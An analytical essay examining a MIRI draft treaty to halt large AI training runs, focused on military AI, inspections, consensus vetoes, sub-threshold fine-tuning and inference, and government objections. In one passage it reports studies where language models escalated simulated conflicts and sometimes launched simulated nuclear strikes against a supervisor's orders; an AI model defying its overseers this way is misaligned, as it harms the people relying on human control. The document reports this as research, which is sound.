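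The 24-hour deadline is short enough to catch a large set of machines, especially with searches at the gate, but it may not prevent a violation. An accuser may first ask for an explanation under Article XI, which the other government has five days to give. Even if the Council then decided instantly, access could take another day. In those six days, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the limit. The inspectors would find the chips, but the finished model might already have been sent abroad over a network.

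The consensus rule is a more serious weakness. Article X makes no exception for when the suspect is the United States or China, the Council's two initial members. If China asked to inspect an American base, the US government could block the inspection by withholding its consent, and China could do the same for its own bases. Scher and colleagues modelled their procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council's members vote to stop it.

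So the procedure is strongest against countries that have no seat. The United States and China could together order an inspection of a French military site, and France could object only to particular inspectors.

The consensus rule could also discourage accusations. An accuser has to persuade the Council with credible evidence, which the suspect will also see if it is a Council member. The US government might stay silent about a hidden Chinese site if the evidence would identify an American spy.

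Drafters could not copy the chemical weapons rule unchanged for a Council of two. Blocking an inspection would take three-quarters of the members, which here means both, so either government could force an inspection of the other. The limit of 20 inspections a year would be the main protection against abuse, and both defence ministries would find that hard to accept. As a compromise, each government could be allowed to order a few inspections a year without the other's consent, with consensus required for any more. Adding members would help only if the Council also stopped deciding by consensus, since otherwise each new member could veto inspections of its own sites.

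### Can intelligence and whistleblowers make up for the veto?

Besides challenge inspections, the MIRI draft relies on monitoring by individual states. Article X gives the United States and China the right to run their own verification programmes using their intelligence services. It also tells every state to use its national technical means (its own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing) to check that others comply. States promise not to interfere with these systems or deliberately conceal anything from them. Scher and colleagues took this language from the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences. A government that deliberately hid an undeclared data centre from satellites would break the agreement both by failing to declare it and by concealing it.

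For large sites, this probably makes up for much of the veto. The US government needs no permission to photograph China from space, and it could become fairly confident about a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more without sending anyone inside. It could then raise the matter with China or decide for itself how to respond.

Intelligence is a much weaker substitute in the case of the ministry's 1,000 chips. Satellites would add little, and Scher and colleagues accept that gathering intelligence on work inside a rival's military facilities may not be feasible. Even good intelligence may convince only the government that collected it because, as Baker and colleagues point out, other countries would find it harder to verify. Inspectors who had walked through the building could settle a dispute over such intelligence. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA has acted on members' intelligence,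 calling for a special inspection in North Korea after receiving information about undeclared plutonium production.

Countries without large intelligence services would be worse off. The technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China, but other members have no right to the same information. If those two governments disagreed about a suspected site, the rest would have little independent evidence for deciding whom to believe.

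Whistleblowers might reveal sites that satellites cannot detect, and Article X offers them unusually strong protection. It covers researchers, public officials, contractors and their families. States may not dismiss, prosecute or imprison them for reporting a violation in good faith, and any contract that forbids such a report is void. Other members must offer them asylum and help them travel safely. There is some precedent for this in American law. A 1949 act allowed the CIA to bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 act offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

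But the government running the secret site would also have to honour most of these promises. A technician who reported the site would be revealing military secrets, and a state already breaking the training limit would have little reason to respect the ban on prosecuting her. Asylum is more credible because another country provides it, but she would have to leave the country first. Scher and colleagues consider paying whistleblowers, which might persuade more people to take the risk, but they warn that governments may see this as paying citizens to betray their country.

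The draft's rules on information could also endanger whistleblowers. The technical body must keep their identities secret except when disclosure is strictly necessary, but another paragraph forbids it to withhold any information from the United States or China. If a Chinese technician reported a hidden Chinese site to the technical body, the body would apparently have to tell the Chinese government about the report. Even if her name were left out, the details might reveal who she was. She would be safer informing the US government directly, and Article X protects that too, but her own government would probably call it espionage. Drafters could reduce the risk by allowing the technical body to withhold a whistleblower's report from the accused government.

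## What could a military still do in secret below the thresholds?

A defence ministry can do a great deal of AI work without a hidden data centre. Under the MIRI draft, it may run any model that existed before the agreement, and train or adapt a model using less than 10^22 FLOP without oversight or approval. It could use these models to sort intercepted messages, choose targets or look for weaknesses in a rival's networks, all without telling the agency.

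An agency that doesn't ask what a large run is for has no ground to object when a ministry uses a small run, or a permitted model, to plan an attack. How much this matters depends on what armed forces can do with the computing power that the rule leaves unregulated.

### Fine-tuning a public model

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a Reuters report by Pomfret and Pang (2024), describes a June 2024 paper by six Chinese researchers. They came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters that anyone can download, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They intended the resulting model, ChatBIT, to process intelligence and supply information for operational decisions, and hoped to try it later in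 strategic planning, simulation training and command.

Reuters could not confirm how much computing power ChatBIT had needed, but the usual shortcut of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives a rough figure. If each record was 500 tokens long, which is an assumption:

- 100,000 records × 500 tokens = 5 × 10^7 tokens
- 6 × 13 billion parameters × 5 × 10^7 tokens = about 4 × 10^18 FLOP
- 10^22 FLOP ÷ 4 × 10^18 FLOP = about 2,500

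The run was therefore about 2,500 times smaller than the Monitored Threshold, and a single H100 could do the computation in little more than an hour. The assumed length of the records hardly affects this conclusion, because each record would have to contain about 1.3 million tokens, roughly ten novels, before the run reached 10^22 FLOP.

It is unclear how good ChatBIT was. The researchers claimed that it beat some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not define performance or say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what the researchers had achieved. Meta had an interest in playing down the military value of its models, but she was probably right that so little data adds few new abilities. That would mean most of ChatBIT's ability came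 from Meta's original training, which a limit on new training cannot undo.

Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. But Meta had few ways to enforce the ban on a model that anyone could download. A treaty would carry more legal weight than a licence, but someone would still have to detect the violation, and ChatBIT became known because its makers published a paper.

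Pomfret and Pang also found a paper in which two researchers at AVIC, a Chinese aviation company, described using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare. A commentary by RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, urged governments to watch military uses of open models more closely and repeated that Meta's ban was hard to enforce. Western armed forces will probably do similar work with newer models. According to Fujimoto and Benz, defence contractors have partnered with leading AI companies to build military applications on the AI companies' most advanced models.

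### Reinforcement learning takes more computation

Reinforcement learning suits military problems where a computer can score each attempt, such as intercepting a missile in a simulator or routing supplies around a destroyed bridge. It usually takes far more computation than fine-tuning on existing records, because the model has to make a very large number of attempts.

Suppose a ministry trains a model the size of ChatBIT this way. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about 6 more. Ten million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would need about 10^22 FLOP, enough to reach the Monitored Threshold. The MIRI draft expressly counts reinforcement learning as training, so the attempts would presumably count towards the total.

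A modern reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, may need much more than this. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train in total, and that DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it, took about 4 × 10^24. The difference suggests that the extra training took about 10^24 FLOP, ten times the draft's limit for post-training. Both totals are rounded, so the true difference could be anything from very little to twice that much.

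| Adaptation | Approximate FLOP | Position under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| 13-billion-parameter model, 100,000 records of 500 tokens | 4 × 10^18 | 2,500 times below the Monitored Threshold |
| 405-billion-parameter model, the same records | 1.2 × 10^20 | 80 times below the Monitored Threshold |
| 13-billion-parameter model, ten million attempts of 10,000 tokens | 10^22 | At the Monitored Threshold |
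| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | Perhaps 10^24 | Perhaps ten times the post-training limit |

The draft would let a ministry teach an existing model military vocabulary and procedures, but it would probably stop the ministry from turning an ordinary large model into a strong reasoning model. The ministry might not need to do that, because DeepSeek has published R1's parameters and anyone can start from a model that already reasons at length.

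### Training on another model's outputs

A ministry could also use distillation, training a small model to imitate a large existing one. The small model might run on a ship or vehicle without a reliable connection to a data centre.

The small model would normally be weaker than its teacher. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, describes a process that could go further. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, uses the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go:

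1. A model suggests good moves by something like intuition.
2. A search program uses the model thousands of times to look many moves ahead. The two together play better than the model alone, but much more slowly.
3. The pair plays 25,000 games against itself.
4. Further training teaches the model to predict the moves that the slow pair chose, so the model becomes a better player by itself.
5. The cycle starts again from the improved model.

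Ord thinks that a similar cycle might make language models improve very rapidly. Go suits this cycle because its rules determine who has won. A simulated air battle also has a winner, but what a model learns from it is only as accurate as the simulator. An assessment of a foreign leader's intentions is much harder to score.

The MIRI draft includes "iterative self-play" in its definition of a training run, so the practice games in such a cycle would presumably count towards the limits. A single batch of examples written by another model apparently would not. The drafters could remove the inconsistency by counting the computation a developer uses to generate private training data, as the European Commission's guidelines already do. Even then, nobody would check the ministry's calculations below 10^22 FLOP.

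### Letting a permitted model think for longer

Letting a model reason for longer, or try a problem many times, is inference and so falls outside the limits on training. Ord cites research suggesting that ten times more inference often improves performance as much as roughly three to ten times more pre-training. He offers a rule of thumb between the two, which amounts to:

**effective training compute = actual training compute × (increase in inference)^0.7**

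By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the normal computation per answer performs like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. A ministry could therefore train a model exactly at the Strict Threshold and, on some tasks, get the performance of a model trained with several hundred times as much computation.

Longer reasoning helps most on tasks where a program can check the answer or where a person would need many steps. Looking for a flaw in a rival's software is one such task, since the attacker can test whether the flaw works. Ord also warns that many methods stop improving at some point, however much computation the owner adds. When he wrote, he thought a GPT-4-level model might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase, but developers were quickly pushing that point higher. OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much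 computation as its smallest reasoning model.

The computation needed for each answer also limits what a military could do. A cluster that normally answers a million questions a day could answer only a hundred if each took 10,000 times as much computation. An intelligence agency could not sort all its intercepted messages this way, but a cyber command might be satisfied with a hundred very good answers.

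An agency could try to regulate the use of AI models directly, but existing compute thresholds offer no precedent. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that neither the EU AI Act's threshold nor the one in a revoked US executive order attaches any obligation to inference. Ansari also rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. Major companies already use technology that could support fifteen of them. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, because such a state could misreport which model it was running or tamper with the monitoring. Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards a developer trained into a model. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, though a second rater checked seven, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one step on the other two.

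The boundary between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that current methods for telling the two apart rely on differences in chip behaviour that may shrink.

### What would the draft's safeguards catch?

The limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training is high enough for most military fine-tuning. With approval, a ministry could train Llama 3.1 405B on about 41 billion tokens within the limit, more than 800 times as much text as ChatBIT used under the assumption above. Without approval, it could still use about 4 billion tokens, which is probably enough for a large collection of classified reports. The limit mainly restricts attempts to give an old model substantially new general abilities.

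The AI Technique Whitelist, the draft's list of approved training methods, applies only above 10^22 FLOP. It covers how a developer trains a model, not what the model learns to do. The draft counts generating training data among the methods behind advanced models, so the agency could presumably leave training on another model's outputs off the list. That would stop such runs above 10^22 FLOP but not below it.

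Article XIII lets the agency require tests of models from declared runs. Scher and colleagues expect these tests to look for dangerous abilities in particular fields, and they suggest examining training data for dangerous tasks, such as automating AI research. An inspector might therefore notice that a ministry had trained a model to select targets. But the tests' stated purpose is to show whether the treaty's limits need to change, and the draft does not list target selection as a prohibited ability. The agency could pause a run that showed "worrisome" capabilities or behaviours. The draft does not define "worrisome", so the two superpowers would probably argue over whether the term covered a good targeting model.

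The tests also give a defence ministry a reason to keep its most secret training runs small. Article XIII allows the Director-General to share detailed information with other governments or the public if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. A ministry would not want a foreign official to have that discretion over its model, and it could avoid the risk by keeping the run below 10^22 FLOP, so the agency would not test the model. Models that existed before the agreement are also exempt from testing, unless someone puts them through a declared run.

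The agency could learn something about what militaries can do below the thresholds without entering a military site. Its staff could adapt public models with less than 10^22 FLOP and test how well they performed at tasks such as finding software flaws. They could also give the models much longer to reason. Scher and colleagues already want the agency to watch for new ways of prompting that greatly improve old models. Such experiments would show whether the limits were still low enough, although they would lack a ministry's classified data and would not reveal what any particular ministry was doing.

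### Does permission for specific applications cover weapons?

The research restrictions in Article VIII of the MIRI draft do not apply to work on specific applications, as long as the work does not advance general cognitive abilities. Work on many weapons would be exempt under this rule, although the draft's examples, such as "robotics for specific tasks", sound civilian.

Software that guides a drone towards armoured vehicles would fairly easily qualify as permitted research. It has to recognise shapes and control a small aircraft, and neither ability brings it much closer to superintelligence. A system that proposes targets by combining photographs, intercepted calls and reports is a less clear case, since it may depend on a general language model. If a defence ministry only connected an existing model to its databases, it would probably not be doing restricted research.

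Cyber weapons are the hardest case. A model that breaks into well-defended networks needs to program, plan and recover from mistakes, and training that improves these skills might also make it better at AI research. If a ministry said it was working on one application and its rival said the work advanced general abilities, both could be right.

The agency's Research Controls division would decide where the boundary lay, and every member state would have a representative in it. A ministry that wanted a ruling on a secret cyber project would have to describe the project to people who answered to foreign governments, so it would be tempted to decide for itself instead of asking.

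A favourable ruling on the research would not raise the limits on training. For a run above 10^24 FLOP, the ministry would still need one of the exceptions in Article IV, which either superpower can veto. The permission for specific applications therefore matters most for small systems, which the agency is also least likely to see.

### Should the treaty tolerate narrow military uses?

One argument for tolerating military systems below the thresholds is that they are unlikely to undermine the treaty's aim of preventing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues consider models trained with 10^22 FLOP to have been harmless so far in this respect. A system that identifies submarines could help to win a war, but it is very unlikely to escape human control and take over the world. Arms-control treaties usually leave most weapons alone. The nuclear test ban, for example, does not restrict missiles,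 and few people regard this as a reason to reject it. Policing every military use of AI would also be far more intrusive than checking whether chips are being used for training.

Fujimoto and Benz argue that focusing on superintelligent AI may leave the immediate risks of military systems unaddressed. They describe an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models, including GPT-4 and a version of Llama 2, played national leaders in simulated conflicts. All five tended to escalate at first, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A later study by Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models and found that models sometimes launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, a problem that better reasoning did not remove. These were simulations, and an officer might ignore a model's advice in a real crisis. But the models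 already exist, and a limit on new training would not stop an army from consulting them.

Permitted secrecy could also damage the treaty itself. Suppose Chinese hackers used AI to break into American military networks much faster than anyone had thought possible. They might have legally given an old model a little extra training and a great deal of time to reason, or China might have secretly trained a new model with 10^25 FLOP, which the treaty forbids. American analysts might have no way to tell which had happened. The more armed forces can lawfully achieve in secret, the easier it becomes to mistake a legal programme for a forbidden one. Such a mistake could lead to sabotage or even military strikes, which Article XII can justify if there is "credible evidence" that a state is trying to build superintelligence.

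The second argument is a good reason to have separate rules on military use, but not to put them in the same treaty. Governments have struggled to agree on such rules. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026), describes more than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments accept that the laws of war apply and that humans must remain responsible. Support is growing for a ban on weapons that cannot comply with those laws and for restrictions on the rest. But governments still disagreed in 2025 about which weapons belonged in which group, and even about whether the definition should include the word "lethal".

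The major powers are among the obstacles to an agreement on autonomous weapons. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on these weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, and China abstained. The United States and Russia also opposed a second resolution, on military AI more broadly, which scheduled three days of informal discussions in Geneva for June 2026. A limit on training might be delayed for a very long time if it depended on agreement about autonomous weapons.

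The two kinds of rule also rest on different principles. When the UN Secretary-General asked governments for their views on military AI, many wanted rules based on how armed forces use the technology, not on the technology itself. A purpose-blind agency could not easily enforce such rules. They belong in a separate agreement, much of which would probably have to rely on promises. For example, the Secretary-General has urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that only humans will decide to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders could hardly verify that promise, but a government would give up little by making it, and officers could cite it if someone proposed automating the decision.

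### What if stronger models already exist when the treaty starts?

The argument for tolerating military use depends on how capable models are when the agreement takes effect, because armed forces could keep using them. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by being run. Models have improved considerably since then, so negotiators would have to judge this again.

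Armed forces could still benefit from a stronger starting model under a fixed limit on post-training. Larger models use up the allowance faster. With 10^22 FLOP, a ministry could train a model of two trillion parameters on only about 800 million tokens, compared with 4 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. But 800 million tokens is still 17 times as much text as ChatBIT used, and the larger model might need less further training. A cyber command could also acquire a model already good at breaking into networks and use it without further training.

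The most serious change would come from models that can do AI research. A military laboratory could use them to break the treaty's research restrictions without a large training run or many scientists, and its chips would appear to be doing ordinary inference. Scher and colleagues say it is much harder to check that an existing model is not doing dangerous research than to check that nobody is training a new one. They warn that verification might become impossible if governments waited too long.

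The agency would then have to find out what military models were being used for, and Ansari's ratings suggest it has no adequate way to do this against a capable state. If running a model could itself be a prohibited activity, the shutdown rule in Article VII could apply to every large military cluster that runs a strong model, not only those that might be training one. The United States and China could each veto a shutdown of their own clusters, and their laboratories could then continue the research in secret.

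A limit on total inference could be applied without knowing what the inference was for, but it would restrict hospitals as much as armies. Governments could instead keep the strongest models only at monitored sites, if nobody had already published them or copied them elsewhere. Both measures would be easier to introduce before militaries widely used such models.

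## Why do governments object, and what do the designs offer them?

Any limit on military AI needs the consent of the governments whose armed forces it would restrict. They have four reasons to refuse: they would lose authority over their own defence, foreign inspectors might learn their secrets, a rival might cheat, and some members would have far more power than others. Meeting one objection can strengthen another. More inspections reduce the fear of cheating but expose more secrets. Giving two governments a veto protects their authority but makes the agreement less equal for the other members.

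### Authority over national defence

The US government has objected most openly. In September 2025 it told the UN Security Council that centralised control and global governance of AI would stifle innovation and empower authoritarian uses of the technology, as Bruun and colleagues report. The next day it stayed away from the launch of a new UN forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump has since said that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's name for AI.

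Yet the forum covered only non-military uses of AI. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025, together with an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI that has the same limit. The panel's 40 members, whom the Assembly appointed in early 2026, assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI but do not prescribe policy. If the United States rejects a forum for discussing civilian AI, it would presumably object much more strongly to an agency that could forbid the Pentagon's training runs.

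The panel's findings about large models might well apply to military models, because the training methods are the same. But the panel has no mandate to study how armed forces use them, so a government can accept its findings without answering questions about its own military programme.

Britain also cited national security, along with concerns about "global governance", when it declined to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, although the text dealt mainly with access to AI, sustainability and economic growth. Some commentators suspected other motives, such as disapproval of the summit's move away from safety or a wish to stay close to Washington.

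China signed the Paris declaration and supports global governance of AI in principle. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 relies heavily on cooperation between states and on helping poorer countries build capacity, and China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Bruun and colleagues discuss both under the governance of civilian AI. On military AI, China abstained on the UN resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2025, but it did not oppose or abstain on the broader resolution that arranged talks in Geneva. A government gives up very little by taking part in talks, so this is almost no evidence of whether China would accept a limit on its army's AI training.

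Governments are expanding military AI. In its October 2025 strategy for spreading the use of AI, the European Commission names defence as one of 11 priority sectors and plans highly secure computing capacity for it. US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth has announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to an Epoch Times report (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

The MIRI draft addresses the loss of authority by putting the two strongest governments in charge. Scher and colleagues also reply to the American point about authoritarianism. They accept that governments could abuse centralised data centres, monitored training and the tracking of researchers, but argue that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. That reply will persuade only a government that expects somebody to build superintelligence fairly soon,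 because one that doubts this will see little benefit to justify the new surveillance powers.

### Secrets

Governments guard military information even from close allies. Under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a member state may withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The MIRI draft would go much further in the other direction, requiring the United States and China to let each other's inspectors into military sites.

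Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their plan. Their draft should reduce leaks by supervising access to data and making checks lighter at sensitive sites. But the automated methods that would make inspections less intrusive are not ready, so the most intrusive inspections would come first, when the two governments trusted each other least.

The two governments have so far offered to share only much less sensitive information. In a speech on 10 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). A government can explain how it tests models without handing over any model or training data.

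### Fear that a rival will cheat

American officials describe their country's lead in AI as a form of defence. On 20 November Bessent said that US laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Trump said, "whoever wins SI wins." A government that holds this view would consider a halt safe only if it were sure that China had stopped too, although neither man was accusing China of planning to break a treaty.

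Trump and President Xi Jinping reached an understanding about military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, notes that China's foreign ministry said AI should remain under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether an officer would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

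The understanding appears to go further than the one Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But it is still a promise about use, so it would not limit what either army may train. Governments that fear cheating can make such a promise because they would lose little if the other side broke it, but they would lose much more by obeying a training limit that their rival ignored.

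The MIRI draft would let both governments use their own intelligence services to check compliance, so that neither has to rely solely on the agency's findings. However, each could still veto an inspection of its own sites.

Some critics think the draft should get rid of the chips, because a government that broke the agreement could quickly start a forbidden training run as long as large data centres exist. Scher and colleagues reply that without existing chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would also lose the safe uses of AI. They are optimistic that strong verification would be enough if governments were willing to enforce the rules. Keeping the chips seems a reasonable trade-off for hospitals and businesses, but a defence ministry would have to rely on its own government to react to a violation within days.

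### How far have the United States and China got?

The Chinese and US governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another round of the dialogue in November. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 gave the date of that round as 27 November in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

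Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round. Placing the dialogue under trade talks may have made it easier to start, but neither man runs a defence ministry, and a limit on military AI training would need defence ministers' agreement.

The drafters' plan for a staged start gives a way to judge this progress. The Shenzhen understanding comes fairly close to the first stage, a promise not to use AI for certain purposes. The incident channel falls short of the second, the yearly exchange of information about AI systems, because a government can report an accident without revealing what else it is building. The two governments are still far from the third stage, negotiating the ban on large training runs.

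Staging the commitments would help a suspicious defence ministry, which could see whether its rival kept small promises before making large ones itself. But the early promises are hard to check. If neither government can tell whether the other keeps a human involved in military decisions, years of apparent compliance will give neither much reason to trust the other to keep to a training limit.

### Unequal power between members

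Countries outside the two leading powers have said they want a say in the decisions. When the UN Secretary-General collected views on military AI in 2025, states named growing technological inequality among the dangers. His report also records the view that initiatives outside the UN, though useful, could undermine more inclusive efforts. At the launch of the Global Dialogue, he promised that "every country will have a seat at the table of AI". The scientific panel must have one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

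The MIRI draft begins with a council of two. Its main offers are worth much more to those two governments than to the rest:

| What the MIRI draft offers | United States and China | Members without a council seat |
|---|---|---|
| Control over lasting changes to the rules | A veto each | May recommend amendments |
| Verification | Their own programmes, plus everything the agency learns | Their own intelligence, with no right to the agency's information |
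| Military training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Each needs the other's approval | Need approval from both |
| Existing models | May keep using them | May keep using them |
| Staged start | Negotiate the early stages | Mostly join later |

The same right to keep using existing models would be worth more to the United States and China than to other countries. American and Chinese developers built most of the strongest models, so their governments would have the easiest access to them. Other armed forces could download public models or buy access from a foreign company, which might later cut them off.

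Scher and colleagues expect the council to add states with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development". They want as many countries as possible to join the agreement itself. Countries that join would gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and reluctant countries could face economic sanctions.

### What would the other nuclear-armed states get?

Seven countries besides the United States and China have nuclear weapons: Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. None of them would have a seat at first. The United States and China would still need their cooperation. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only those two countries halted, the next closest developer could overtake them, probably within a couple of years.

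These seven governments have taken different positions at the UN. Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against both resolutions on military AI in December 2025. Britain, France and Pakistan co-sponsored the broader one. In September, France and Pakistan had also joined 40 other countries in calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. India had reservations about a proposed phrase on human control, because it was unclear whether the requirement would apply to a weapon's design as well as its use. The votes concerned discussions and weapons, so they are weak evidence of how these governments would view a training limit, but at least France and Pakistan seem open to new rules.

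Nuclear weapons would protect these countries from some kinds of pressure but would not remove the military objection to the draft. The French government might worry that American or Chinese models could help find its missile submarines, while its defence ministry would need permission from both countries to train a medium-sized model in response. A seat on the council would largely solve this problem for France, but it would also give France a veto. If all seven countries received seats, nine governments would have to agree on every important decision.

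Russia shows how difficult it would be to choose the council's members. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that President Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Only Trump and Xi reached the understanding on military AI. Russia matters much more in nuclear weapons than in AI development, but its government would probably not accept that as a reason to leave it off a council that could restrict its armed forces.

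Drafters could offer countries without a seat rights that fall short of a veto, such as choosing an inspector from a third country for their military training runs, or seeing a summary of what inspectors found at American and Chinese sites. These rights would not make the members equal, but each would give smaller powers more than a promise that the two largest were watching each other.

### Taiwan

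Taiwan has more leverage over AI hardware than almost anyone because TSMC's factories are there. The MIRI draft's tracking of new chips could hardly work without Taiwan's cooperation. But China claims the island as its own territory and would almost certainly refuse it a council seat, or even membership as a state.

If Taiwan joined on the same terms as other members without a seat, its defence ministry would need a Chinese inspector's approval to train a model with 10^23 FLOP. The agency would also pass the locations of Taiwan's large military computers to the Chinese government, the one most likely to attack them. No other country would have as strong a reason to refuse. Staying out would also be risky, because the draft's export controls and pressure are aimed mainly at countries that do not join.

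A separate inspection arrangement for Taiwan might avoid the question of its legal status. The International Atomic Energy Agency has continued to inspect nuclear sites there since Taiwan lost its place at the UN in 1971, so inspection does not require recognition as a state. Inspectors from countries acceptable to both sides could count chips at the factories without passing on details of military sites. China would then have to trust other people's figures for the world's most important chip factories, and these might not reassure it if it suspected that Taiwan was diverting chips to the US armed forces.

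### States with little AI of their own

The limits themselves would hardly restrict a country that has no large data centres and no plans to build any. It might even welcome them, because they would stop the largest armed forces from training ever stronger models. But it would object that two foreign governments could change the rules without its consent.

Access to computing is the main benefit on offer, but its value depends on how firmly the agreement guarantees it. The United States already uses access to chips to apply pressure. In November 2026 it tightened controls on the advanced chips that Chinese customers can buy or rent in overseas data centres, and Bessent said that the H200 was still the best Nvidia chip China could obtain under licence. A smaller country might reasonably fear the same treatment in a later dispute. The draft would be more attractive if it gave members a right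 to a stated amount of computing for permitted work, which they could lose only by breaking the agreement.

The chip controls are also a problem for the two leading powers. China would probably expect them to end if it joined an agreement that promised members access to AI infrastructure. The US government would then have to give up its main tool for slowing Chinese AI just as it halted its own largest training runs.

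### Could governments ever agree to it?

Critics doubt that a superpower would sign away power it might never get back. They say that if China proposed the agreement, American politicians could call it a trick to slow the United States down, and other countries could call the two-member council a power grab.

Scher and colleagues expect the missing political will to appear if leaders come to understand the danger, and argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to make them act. Under the proposed agreement, a country outside the council could get chips to run existing models if it joined. If it refused, it might get none and risk having its AI projects disrupted. This could persuade other countries to join once the United States and China had agreed, but it gives those two much less reason to agree in the first place. Their agreement depends almost entirely on their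 leaders becoming more worried.

Trump's statements give little sign of that. Frudd reports that after the Shenzhen summit Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets and give up the American lead. By his own standard, Trump would probably reject a halt to large training runs, but he might accept advance notice of them.

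Some people in the industry and some politicians are pressing for stronger action, but they focus on companies. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity might not keep control of superintelligence and urging AI researchers to leave their "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US Congress, shared it and called on Congress to "rein in frontier AI labs", pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The passages VOA quotes from the two appeals do not mention military programmes. An outright ban on superintelligence could bind the Pentagon, but a law that regulated only AI companies would not cover the government's own training runs.

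Other critics accept the need for an international agreement but think a halt lasting decades would collapse. Some have tested such agreements in war games and report that they often break down. They would rather let a few closely supervised projects keep building stronger models slowly and use them for safety research while the agreement lasts. Supporters of a halt answer that the agency could approve such work once someone had shown that it was safe.

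A defence ministry might accept supervised development more readily, since it could hope to benefit from the stronger models. But it would want to know who controlled those models and whether its rival could use them, and the four objections would also apply to the joint projects.

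## What happens if a state refuses inspection or withdraws?

A government that has joined the agreement may still refuse to let inspectors enter a site it considers vital. For example, if the MIRI draft were in force, American satellites might photograph an unregistered building on a Chinese military base with enough cooling for 10,000 H100-equivalents. China might say the building handles military communications and refuse to let anyone in. The same dispute could arise with the roles reversed.

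### From complaint to deadlock

Article XI sets out how members should settle such a dispute:

1. The US government tells China what it suspects, and informs the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time.
2. China acknowledges the message within 36 hours and explains itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, allows ten days.
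3. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the US government asks the Council for help. The Council can have the technical body gather documents, hold closed technical sessions or approve a challenge inspection.
4. The Council decides whether China has broken the agreement. If it finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, require China to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

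The draft sets no deadlines after the second step. From then on, the Council decides by consensus, and an accused member does not have to abstain. China can therefore block a finding as well as an inspection.

A nuclear-armed member without a seat, such as Pakistan, could not block a finding against it. If it refused access, the United States and China could find a violation and recommend force within days. In the earlier version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, a majority of the council makes such findings, so no accused member could block one alone.

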